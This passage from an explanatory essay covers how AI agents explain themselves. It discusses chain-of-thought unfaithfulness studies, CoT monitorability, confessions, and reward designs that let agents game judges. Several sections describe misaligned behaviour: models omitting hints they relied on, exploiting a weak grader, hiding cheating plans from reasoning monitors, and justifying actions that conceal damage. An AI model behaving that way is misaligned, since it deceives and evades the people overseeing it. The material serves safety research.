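Their starting point was a decoder, a small network that reads the agent's internal activity, like the probes in the Sokoban experiment, and puts the result into a message. The message has no effect on the agent, so it doesn't show that the agent uses the information. An obvious remedy is to feed each message back to the agent as part of its next input. The agent's memory is then updated from three things:

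new memory = f( new observation, last message, old memory )

This barely helps, because the message repeats what is in the old memory. The agent does just as well if it ignores the message, so training doesn't teach it to use the message.

Causal Self-Talk removes the duplicate. During training, the method replaces the old memory with one from earlier in the same episode but keeps the latest message:

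altered memory = f( new observation, last message, earlier memory )

The agent is now like someone who wakes up with no memory of the day and finds a note in their own handwriting. Anything it has learned since the earlier memory has to come from the note. Roy and colleagues always went back to the start of the episode, and they tried three ways of training the agent to use the message:

- In the reward version, the replacement happened during play, with a 3% chance at every step. The agent then had to carry on and earn what reward it could.
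- In the memory version, training used recordings of past play and penalised any difference between the altered memory and the real one.
- In the policy version, training also used recordings, but it penalised any difference between the actions the altered agent would choose and those the unaltered agent would choose.

The test took place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing an identical duck. Every duck had one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent could read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent received an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earned a reward for bumping into the right duck. It then went back to the central room with a new instruction. There was a 10% chance that the names had been shuffled, so the agent did best if it remembered the name of the duck in each room and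 noticed when the names changed.

In one version of the experiment, the message listed a room for each of the four names. In another, it was a sentence giving the location of the duck the agent was looking for. Roy and colleagues trained both kinds of message on the ducks' true locations so the words would keep their ordinary meaning.

They measured faithfulness in two ways. Correlational faithfulness is how well the message matches the room the agent visits next when nobody interferes. To measure causal faithfulness, they started each search by inserting a message that the duck was in a randomly chosen room, then checked whether the agent went there.

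All the agents earned similarly high rewards, and the messages from Causal Self-Talk matched their behaviour about as well as an ordinary decoder's. The methods differed in how the agents responded when the researchers changed the messages. Changing an ordinary decoder's output can't affect the agent, and feeding that output back to the agent raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. With the four-room messages, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised causal faithfulness substantially. With sentences, the reward version worked best and the policy version moderately well, while the memory version either disrupted learning or had no effect.

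The researchers could also use the messages to help the agent. They shuffled the ducks before every search, which made the agent's memory useless, and gave the agent the right duck's true location through the message. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use the message to find it.

This is good evidence that the messages can control the agent, but weaker evidence that they do so in normal play. Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode to make an inserted message effective, which left the message as the agent's only source of information about the ducks. In normal play the memory is intact and contains the same information, so the agent could be relying on its memory while the message merely matches it.

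The messages also give only the agent's beliefs about where the ducks are. Roy and colleagues note that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also need the agent's goals, plans and model of the world. An agent could learn to report these in the same way, but somebody would have to supply suitable training data, and a duck's position is much easier to label than a plan.

### Hints that language models don't mention

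Language models can already explain themselves in ordinary English. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used the technique and estimated that almost a quarter treated it as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

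Nisbett and Wilson's method works on language models too, since an experimenter can introduce an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that these changed models' answers without being mentioned in the reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

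The AI company Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that study and repeats its design on a larger scale. The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without permission.

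In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models didn't leave it out to be brief. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

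Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options. He checked the reasoning in two ways. In one, he searched for telltale words and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In the other, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it.

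| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by word search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the formatting | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

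The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A model may mention that opinion and then argue independently for the same answer. The word search would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a judge looking for signs that the model relied on the hint might not.

By the stricter method, the 12 models scored from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their scores weren't strongly related to their size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated and that his judge used a broader definition. So these percentages are results from a particular test, not general rates of honesty.

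Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no influence for the model to report. Young counts every switch to the hinted answer, but a model that is unsure of its answer might switch after any change to the prompt. Such chance switches could make up a larger share of the cases for weak hints, such as the reminder of a previous answer, which changed only about 11% of answers.

The hint test may also be less useful for newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report saying that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The post itself argues that such tests still mostly work.

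### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They argue that we should also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer.

To do this, they separated the hint's direct effect from the effect it has through the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written with the hint in view, but which didn't mention it, and gave it to the model along with the original question. These invented figures show how the calculation works:

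| Prompt | Reasoning supplied | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 50% |

Here the hint has a direct effect of 20 percentage points and an effect of 40 points through the reasoning. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the reasoning in all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. When the hint revealed the answer in the formatting, the direct effect was generally larger. We would expect this if the model took the answer from the hint and then wrote an argument for it.

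In another test, the researchers sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance reached almost 90% for one model with 16 attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint even when a response doesn't mention it. But the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts unless the model never mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in only 13% of independent attempts would reach 89% after 16, and somebody who reads a single response would usually not see the hint.

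Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising when a response mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the responses it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of all the responses that did. When they repeated two of their other tests on responses without any words from the hint, their conclusions held.

The experiments show that written reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B, the argument is a cause of the answer, but the reader still doesn't learn why the model argued for B. A contrastive explanation of why the model answered B rather than A has to include whatever made the difference. In these experiments, the researchers know that the hint made the difference, apart from any switches that happened by chance. Omitting the hint is therefore more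 serious than omitting one influence among thousands.

### Reasoning that the model needs

A model can use most of these hints without reasoning. It can copy the professor's answer and write anything before it. Results are more encouraging for tasks where the model has to reason to use the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using it.

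METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that we can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for long or complicated tasks, rather than as an account of how the model thinks. If a model can do a calculation only by writing down the intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the chain of thought. An explanation written after the answer didn't help produce that answer, so it could be a rationalisation.

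Young's results also suggest that people should read the reasoning itself. A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers are usually short and leave out a lot. Either way, someone who saw only the final answer would usually miss the hint.

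This advantage lasts only as long as the model needs to write out its reasoning in a form people can follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

### Whether a model can report its own computations

One way to test an explanation written after the answer is to see whether people can use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test, called counterfactual simulatability, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' explanations often led readers to wrong predictions, and the explanations that people found more plausible were no more reliable. These models are old, but the result clearly shows that an agent can give persuasive explanations that are not true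 of it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it rarely claimed to notice anything when he had added nothing. A model can't work out which concept someone has just inserted from a general theory of why people say things, so the correct reports are evidence that it has some access, though unreliable, to its own internal state.

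Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was a mistake. If he first inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. Editing that state can also make the model defend a choice it never made.

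Training can make models better at reporting the real reasons for their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained language models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, according to randomly chosen weights for features like size and location. The models saw only the choices during training, but they could afterwards report roughly how much weight they gave each feature. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for other kinds of choice. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't find them by guessing what most buyers care about. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their own choices by this kind of guessing.

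In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what happens inside them, such as what information an internal feature represents and how the output would change if someone replaced part of the model's activity. They found the correct answers by experimenting on the model, then trained it to give those answers in words. The models could answer some questions outside their training data, and a model was generally better at explaining itself than a different model was at explaining it.

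The training examples in this study come from interventions on the model, so a plausible explanation counts as wrong if it disagrees with the measured effect. Researchers can therefore supply examples only for questions they can already answer by experiment. For other questions, such as why the model chose one long plan over another, they have to hope that what the model learned carries over.

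## Training agents to predict and explain

Li, Guo and colleagues could train a model to explain itself because their experiments on it had already given them the right answers. Explanations can also be useful during training because an agent that has to work out why an action succeeded, or predict what the action will do, might learn more from each attempt than one that only records rewards.

### Learning from one success

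Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described how a program can learn a general rule from a single example by first proving why the example works. The program needs four things:

- a goal concept, which defines what it should learn to recognise
- one training example that meets the definition
- a domain theory, meaning rules and facts about how things work
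- a criterion for which terms the finished rule may use, so that the program can apply it

In one of their cases, the program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, this is safe if the lower object isn't fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box on a blue end table, and the box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The program then takes two steps:

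1. It explains the example by proving that it meets the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is less than 5, so the box is lighter than the table and safe to stack on it.
2. It generalises by working backwards through the proof and asking what each step requires. "Safe" requires "lighter", "lighter" requires a smaller weight, and the weight comes from volume and density.

Under the resulting rule, any object whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table. The rule leaves out the colours, which the proof never used, but keeps the end table because the proof relied on its default weight.

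The greenhouse agent could learn in the same way. Suppose it closes the vent at a reading of 7 and the temperature rises to 13. A Q-learner with a separate score for each reading would learn only that closing the vent is good at 7. An agent with the equation can prove that closing the vent adds 6 degrees, then work backwards from the temperature of 10 degrees it needs to conclude that closing the vent will succeed at any reading of 4 or more, including readings it has never seen. The agent can't observe the weather or the heater's condition, but it can still use this rule because neither appears in it.

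An error in the theory can make the rule wrong. Suppose the open vent lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, not the 6 the theory assumes. Closing it at 7 then gives 12, which still earns the reward, so the agent's proof reaches the right conclusion about that night. But the rule it derives also covers a reading of 4, where closing the vent gives only 9, too low for the reward. The agent won't notice the error because the method checks that the example meets the goal, not that the temperature matches the theory's prediction.

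Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a good enough theory for most real tasks, and they described three ways in which a theory can fall short:

- It may be incomplete. No economic theory can prove that a share price will double, although a weak one may suggest that a company's cash matters and its president's middle initial doesn't.
- It may be too hard to use. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move is good, but nobody can carry out the proof.
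- It may contradict itself. If the program also knows the end table's volume and density, it may calculate a weight other than 5.

They also accepted that the method only draws out what the learner already knows implicitly. This can still be valuable, since the best strategy for chess is implicit in its rules. But an agent that doesn't know heaters can fail won't discover it by explaining a success. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney replied with six objections to the framework, including that it dealt inadequately with learning from observation.

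Such a program's proof is a faithful explanation of its rule, because the program derived the rule from the proof. Faithfulness is much harder to guarantee for a neural network, which can learn to produce an explanation and an action separately.

### Students who explain things to themselves

People seem to learn more when they explain things to themselves, even if nobody marks the explanations. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes a 1989 study in which eight college students talked through worked examples in physics. The four who later solved more problems, averaging 82%, had produced 15.3 explanations per example, while the other four averaged 46% and had produced 2.8. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect, but a correlation among eight students can't show that explaining caused the better results, since the better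 students may simply have had more to say.

Chi and colleagues therefore prompted 14 eighth-graders to explain each of the 101 sentences in a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the same text twice without prompts. The prompted group's test scores rose by 32 percentage points and the other group's by 22. On the harder questions, which required students to infer things the text didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

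Unequal study time weakens the comparison. The prompted students spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the text and the others 1 hour 6 minutes, although the researchers had tried to keep the times about equal. The prompts also asked about the purpose of particular parts of the system, which may have directed students' attention to what the test would cover. Differences in ability are a less likely explanation, because the prompted students' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier achievement scores.

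One student's explanation shows how the effect might work. The student had read that a part called the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, one pumping blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The student added that the septum is like a wall and keeps the blood from getting mixed up. This wasn't in the text, but common sense suggests it, and it helps answer a question about what would happen if the septum had a hole.

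*The Content of Self-Explanations* identifies two sources of such additions. Students sometimes apply a principle they have already read, which resembles the proofs of Mitchell and colleagues. They also generalise from statements in an example, which gives them knowledge that was missing from their theory. VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992) built Cascade, a computer model of the effect, in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*.

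Explaining doesn't always help. *Eliciting explanations (2016)* reports a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning and made others worse. A learner who uses a false theory to explain an example may well become more confident in the theory.

### Predicting someone else's explanation

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents to predict explanations that were supplied to them. The agents started with no knowledge of language. Their main task was to find the odd one out among four objects in a two-dimensional or three-dimensional room.

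The objects differed in colour, texture, position, and either shape or size. One object was unique in one of these features, while the other features came in pairs. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple, with two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that had looked at only one triangle and the two pentagons might think the triangle was the odd one out, so it had to compare all four objects.

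The environment produced two kinds of explanation during training. Before the agent chose, the environment described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent. Afterwards, it explained which features made the choice right or wrong.

The agent had to predict these sentences as an auxiliary output, meaning one not used to choose actions, and didn't receive them as input. The network's memory fed several outputs, including one that chose actions and one that produced the explanation word by word. Training corrected the explanation whenever it differed from the environment's version. Because the outputs shared a memory, any comparisons it recorded to get the explanation right were also available for choosing actions.

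Agents trained this way solved the tasks more than 90% of the time in both worlds. Without explanations, agents did only moderately well in the flat world and little better than chance in the three-dimensional one. In the flat world they relied on colour and position, and mostly failed when shape or texture mattered.

Lampinen and colleagues made several further comparisons to find out what helped:

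- Reconstructing the whole image, which requires more information than an explanation contains, did not produce the same benefit.
- Explanations about objects in the room that ignored what the agent was doing helped much less, and explanations chosen at random from any room didn't help at all.
- Giving the agent explanations to read, rather than to predict, didn't help either.

The last result probably occurs because a network can ignore an input, but training corrects it if it ignores something it has to predict. Roy and colleagues had a similar problem when their agents ignored messages that repeated what was already in memory.

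### Explanations that settle a confounded question

The CoinRun agent couldn't learn from reward alone whether the coin or the end of the level mattered. Lampinen and colleagues created the same kind of problem on purpose. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to identify it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

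Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature. Other agents learned to give explanations that mentioned only one of the features, and they chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time. The reward was the same in every condition, so the explanations must have caused the difference.

This is good evidence that explanations can determine what an agent learns from confounded data, but not that agents can tell a true explanation from a false one. All three features predicted the reward equally well, and the agents followed whichever one the researchers chose to mention. Training the CoinRun agent to explain its rewards in terms of the right-hand wall would presumably have made its mistake worse.

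### Learning to use a wand

The third set of tasks required experiments. Each episode had four trials, and the same property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward throughout the episode. The agent wasn't told which property it was. In the first three trials no object was unique, but the agent had a magic wand that could change one property of one object per trial. It could, for example, make an object unique in colour, pick it up and see whether it earned a reward.

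In the last trial the wand stopped working, and for each of the three features, a different object was unique. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 in each early trial and 10 in the last.

An agent that guessed among the three unique objects in the last trial would earn 10/3, or about 3.3, on average. Knowing which feature counted would raise that by about 6.7, over twice the total reward available in the three early trials. Two tests are enough to identify the feature. If making an object unique in colour earns nothing, and making one unique in shape earns nothing, the feature must be texture.

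Despite this incentive, agents trained on reward alone failed to learn the task. Agents that also predicted explanations succeeded at a high rate, even in harder episodes where the features came in pairs and the agent had to change one object and then pick up another. Dasgupta and colleagues' network had learned to investigate when trained only on a delayed reward, but that network could set variables directly and read their values, whereas these agents had to work from images.

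The explanations named the relevant feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Because the agent only predicted this sentence and never read it, it had to work out from its experiments that "shape" was the right word. Predicting the explanation therefore gave it a reason to draw a conclusion after every trial, long before the large reward arrived. In the harder episodes, agents trained only on descriptions of the objects learned nothing, while those trained only on explanations of the rewards learned something. Agents needed both to master the task in the time available.

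The environment could supply correct explanations because its designers had programmed the answer into it. In most real tasks, nobody knows the answer in advance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could write explanations where they understand the task, but acknowledge that many promising applications are in areas people don't understand well. An agent trained on a biologist's mistaken explanation of a gene network would learn to repeat the mistake.

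The explanations also described the task rather than the agent. "Correct, because it is uniquely green" can be true whatever led the agent to pick up the green object. As with Roy and colleagues' ordinary decoder, only a faithfulness test could show whether the agent relied on the information it reported.

### Rewarding predictions that come true

A designer who can't supply explanations may still be able to check predictions by comparing them with what happened. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a small, 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. The model was trained on five tasks, including solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, avoiding holes on a frozen lake, finding objects in a building, and moving things with a robot arm.

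The researchers first changed only what the model had to write before each action. They gave it a small reward for using the required format but didn't check whether the contents were true.

| What the model wrote before acting | Sokoban | Robot arm | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Whatever it liked | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| A description of the current state | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
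| A prediction of the next state | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Writing only a prediction was hardly better overall than free reasoning, and it was worse in Sokoban. The combination worked best, perhaps because a model that has misread the current picture can't predict the next one. When the model had to give positions as coordinates instead of in ordinary sentences, its Sokoban score fell from 0.61 to 0.28.

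Wang and colleagues then rewarded the agent for accurate descriptions and predictions. After each turn, a language model compared the description with the actual state and the prediction with the actual next state. Each could add up to 0.5 to the task reward, which might be 10 for success. The overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.82, with the largest gain in Sokoban, from 0.61 to 0.79.

The reward for true statements can't account for all of this, because the researchers also changed how training assigned credit to each turn. In one of the five tasks, drawing a copy of an image, they changed only the credit assignment. When they tested the two changes separately, the reward consistently improved results during training, while the new credit assignment gave significant but inconsistent gains.

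The model also sometimes learned to write generic statements that passed the judge without describing the particular situation. A greenhouse agent might similarly learn to write "the temperature will change in line with the vent", which is true every night and so gives the grower no useful information.

The reward depended on the description and the prediction but not on the reasoning connecting them. A model could therefore receive the full reward even if it predicted the right outcome for the wrong reason. The greenhouse agent, for example, could correctly predict 10 degrees from a table of past readings without identifying the causal links needed to justify that prediction.

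### When predictable failure pays

Rewarding predictions can also change what the agent does. Suppose the vent is already shut, the thermometer reads 6, and the agent is 70% sure that the heater is dead. Before acting, it states a probability p that the greenhouse will reach 10 degrees. It then earns

1 − (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the greenhouse gets warm enough and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the agent's average payoff is

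1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only if p equals q, so the agent does best by stating the probability it believes. If an action succeeds 70% of the time, an agent that honestly forecasts 70% earns 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 if it claims 90%.

The middle term causes the problem. It depends on the action rather than on the agent's honesty, and it is smallest when the result is nearly certain. If the agent does nothing, the greenhouse will warm up only if the weather suddenly improves. Suppose that happens 1% of the time. An honest forecast then scores about 0.99.

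The agent's choice then depends on how much a warm greenhouse is worth (ignoring the cost of the heater):

| Action | Chance of success | Average forecast payoff | Total if success is worth 1 | Total if success is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the heater | 70% | 0.79 | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| Do nothing | 1% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The totals are equal when 0.7w + 0.79 = 0.01w + 0.99, where w is the value of success, so w is about 0.29. Below that, the agent gets more reward by leaving the greenhouse cold and correctly predicting that it will stay cold than by taking the action that would probably succeed. Its prediction is honest, and its choice maximizes its reward.

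The same reward discourages experiments, because the result of a good experiment is hard to predict until the agent knows which hypothesis is true. If the agent thinks it equally likely that the heater is dead or working, a forecast of what will happen when it switches the heater off scores only 0.75 on average, while a forecast for an action with a certain result scores 1. The experiment might still increase the agent's total reward by making later forecasts more accurate, but only if the agent expects to make enough of them.

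A large reward for success reduces the problem. VAGEN gives 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 point per turn for perfect statements. But an agent could earn as much from ten turns of pointless, perfectly described moves as from finishing, unless a time limit or discounting prevents it. Moves in the two grid puzzles have fixed results, so these tasks offered little chance to see whether an agent would avoid uncertain actions.

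A more reliable remedy is to keep the forecast reward from influencing the choice of action. Training adjusts the action using only the task reward, and the forecast using only its accuracy. Replacing the heater then earns 0.7w and doing nothing earns 0.01w, so the agent prefers to replace it however little success is worth.

The software should also record the agent's action, then ask for the forecast, and only then carry the action out. An agent that writes its forecast first can predict failure and then choose an action that fails. When a task has several steps, the forecast reward must not influence later actions, because the agent could use them to make an earlier forecast come true. VAGEN, however, adds the rewards together for each turn and uses the total to adjust everything the model wrote in that turn, including the action.

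An agent can still use what it learns from forecasting to choose better actions when the rewards are separate. Lampinen and colleagues trained the explanation output by correcting its words, so the agent got no reward for choosing actions that were easy to explain. This training still improved the agent's actions because the explanation and action outputs used the same memory.

### Rewarding explanations

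A forecast can be compared with the outcome, but an agent's explanation of why it acted usually can't be checked this way. Developers can instead have a person or a language model grade the explanation, and reward the agent for a high grade. Suppose an agent closes a vent and explains that this adds 6 degrees. The grader can check whether closing the vent adds 6 degrees, but can't tell from the text whether the agent used that fact or looked up a past reward. An agent that did either would get full marks for the same explanation.

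Training on such grades may even favour rationalisation. A Q-learner would be explaining itself faithfully if it said, "I closed the vent because that has usually earned a reward at 4 degrees", but this sounds less intelligent than an account of heat escaping through the vent. If graders prefer the account about heat, the agent will learn to give it while still choosing its actions based on past rewards.

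Graders also discourage honesty if admitting a flaw lowers the reward for the work itself. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for a repair that only appears to work, and would lose all of it by admitting this. The agent then gets more reward by saying nothing.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After a model answers, it gets a further instruction to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. An agent that admits to a fake repair would keep its 10 points and earn more for the admission.

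*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reasoning behind the method. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and collect a reward while keeping what it gained by misbehaving.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the length requirement.

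OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it misbehaves and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so if the model had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says most failures to confess happened because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake.

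OpenAI also tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool, using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers' scores rose with the weak grader but fell with a stronger one, so the model had learned to exploit the weak grader. The confessions became more accurate during the same training, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure to comply.

OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that a grader will accept. This is plausible when the evidence is in the answer, as with the miscounted words. It is less convincing when the false story is "I followed every instruction" and the grader has no good way to check, since a model that had followed every instruction would write the same thing. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that its experiments were small.

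Confessions are also limited to whether the model followed its instructions, and don't explain why it acted as it did. A greenhouse agent could truthfully confess that it had replaced the heater without testing it, and the grower still wouldn't know what result the agent had expected. Confessions don't prevent bad behaviour either, since the model keeps the reward for it. They help only if somebody reads them and acts on them.

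### Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning

A model's chain of thought can be informative partly because nobody has trained it to look good. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalizes the model for planning to cheat, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop writing about it, since either change avoids the penalty. OpenAI therefore tries to hide the reasoning from the graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning.

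It is easy to let graders see a model's reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that this had happened in some of the training of its recent models and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

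OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. According to OpenAI, models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale it examined did not appear to reduce monitorability by much.

Hiding the reasoning only partly protects it. The same network writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so a model trained to sound innocent in its answers may start to do the same in its reasoning. Rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, even if that reasoning was misleading.

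VAGEN has a judge read predictions that the model writes as part of its thinking. The designer of a greenhouse agent could instead ask for the forecast outside the reasoning, as a number that software compares with the thermometer reading. The software would not need to read the reasoning, so a pleasing style would not increase the agent's reward.

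## Requiring a justification before an action is taken

A designer can reward an agent for explaining its actions, or refuse to let it act until it has explained them. These approaches can lead to different behavior when an action the agent can't explain has a high reward. Suppose the greenhouse agent gets a reward of 10 for using a trick it can't explain and 7 for using an ordinary method it can. A bonus of 2 for a good explanation raises the reward for the ordinary method to 9, so the agent still uses the trick. If the agent must give an acceptable justification before acting, it can't use the trick. It also gets no extra reward for explaining the ordinary method more impressively than the grower requires.

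The agents that investigated gene networks had to commit to a diagnosis before trying a rescue, but they could still try the rescue if the diagnosis was wrong. A justification is a condition of acting only if somebody can reject it.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before acting, the agent states the outcome it expects and the causal path that should produce it.
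2. Somebody can judge whether the statement is right.
3. The agent takes, or learns from, only those actions whose justification the judge accepts.
4. Therefore, the agent doesn't learn actions that work for reasons nobody can follow.

The stated causal path might be a rationalisation. This doesn't always matter, because an action can be sound even if the agent chose it for another reason. But suppose an agent earns a reward whenever an inspection finds no damage. It proposes drawing the blinds over a cracked pane and explains that blinds keep heat in. The explanation is true, so the grower accepts it, but the blinds also hide the crack from the inspection. The rule only blocks actions that the agent can't acceptably justify, so it can let through an action with a hidden purpose.

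The judge will also make mistakes, and the agent can benefit from them by trying again. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad justifications, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 different bad justifications has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training has a similar effect over many episodes, because an accepted action can earn its usual reward. The agent therefore still has an incentive to write persuasive explanations even if they earn no bonus themselves.

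The rule can restrict only what the agent does, or it can also affect what the agent learns. Filtering a finished agent's actions blocks bad ones but leaves the policy that proposed them unchanged. Filtering during training can change the policy, but if a later reward strengthens every action that led to it, the agent can still learn a plan in which each step looked reasonable but nobody noticed the overall purpose. Even a perfect filter during training has no control over what a language model learned earlier from text.

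The rule still allows experiments. An agent can justify switching off the heater by explaining what each possible reading would mean, even though it can't predict which one it will get. Random exploration is harder to justify one action at a time, so an agent under this rule will make fewer chance discoveries.

### Proof as the condition

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described the strictest version of the rule. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One deals with the environment and could be an ordinary reinforcement learner, and the other searches for proofs. The program can rewrite any of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

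The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the ways the environment may respond, the rewards and the quantity to maximise. Before switching to a new program, the machine must prove that

u(switch now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

where u is the expected future reward, taking the cost of computing into account.

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might find later. Suppose the machine controls the greenhouse with the vent shut, a reading of 6 and ten cold nights ahead, and is considering a program that replaces the heater immediately. With the costs used earlier, that program is worth 1 on average, which is better than doing nothing. But if further search would soon lead to a program that tests the heater first, worth 2.5, the machine can't prove that switching now is better. In general, Schmidhuber's global optimality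 theorem shows that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected value than waiting for a better one.

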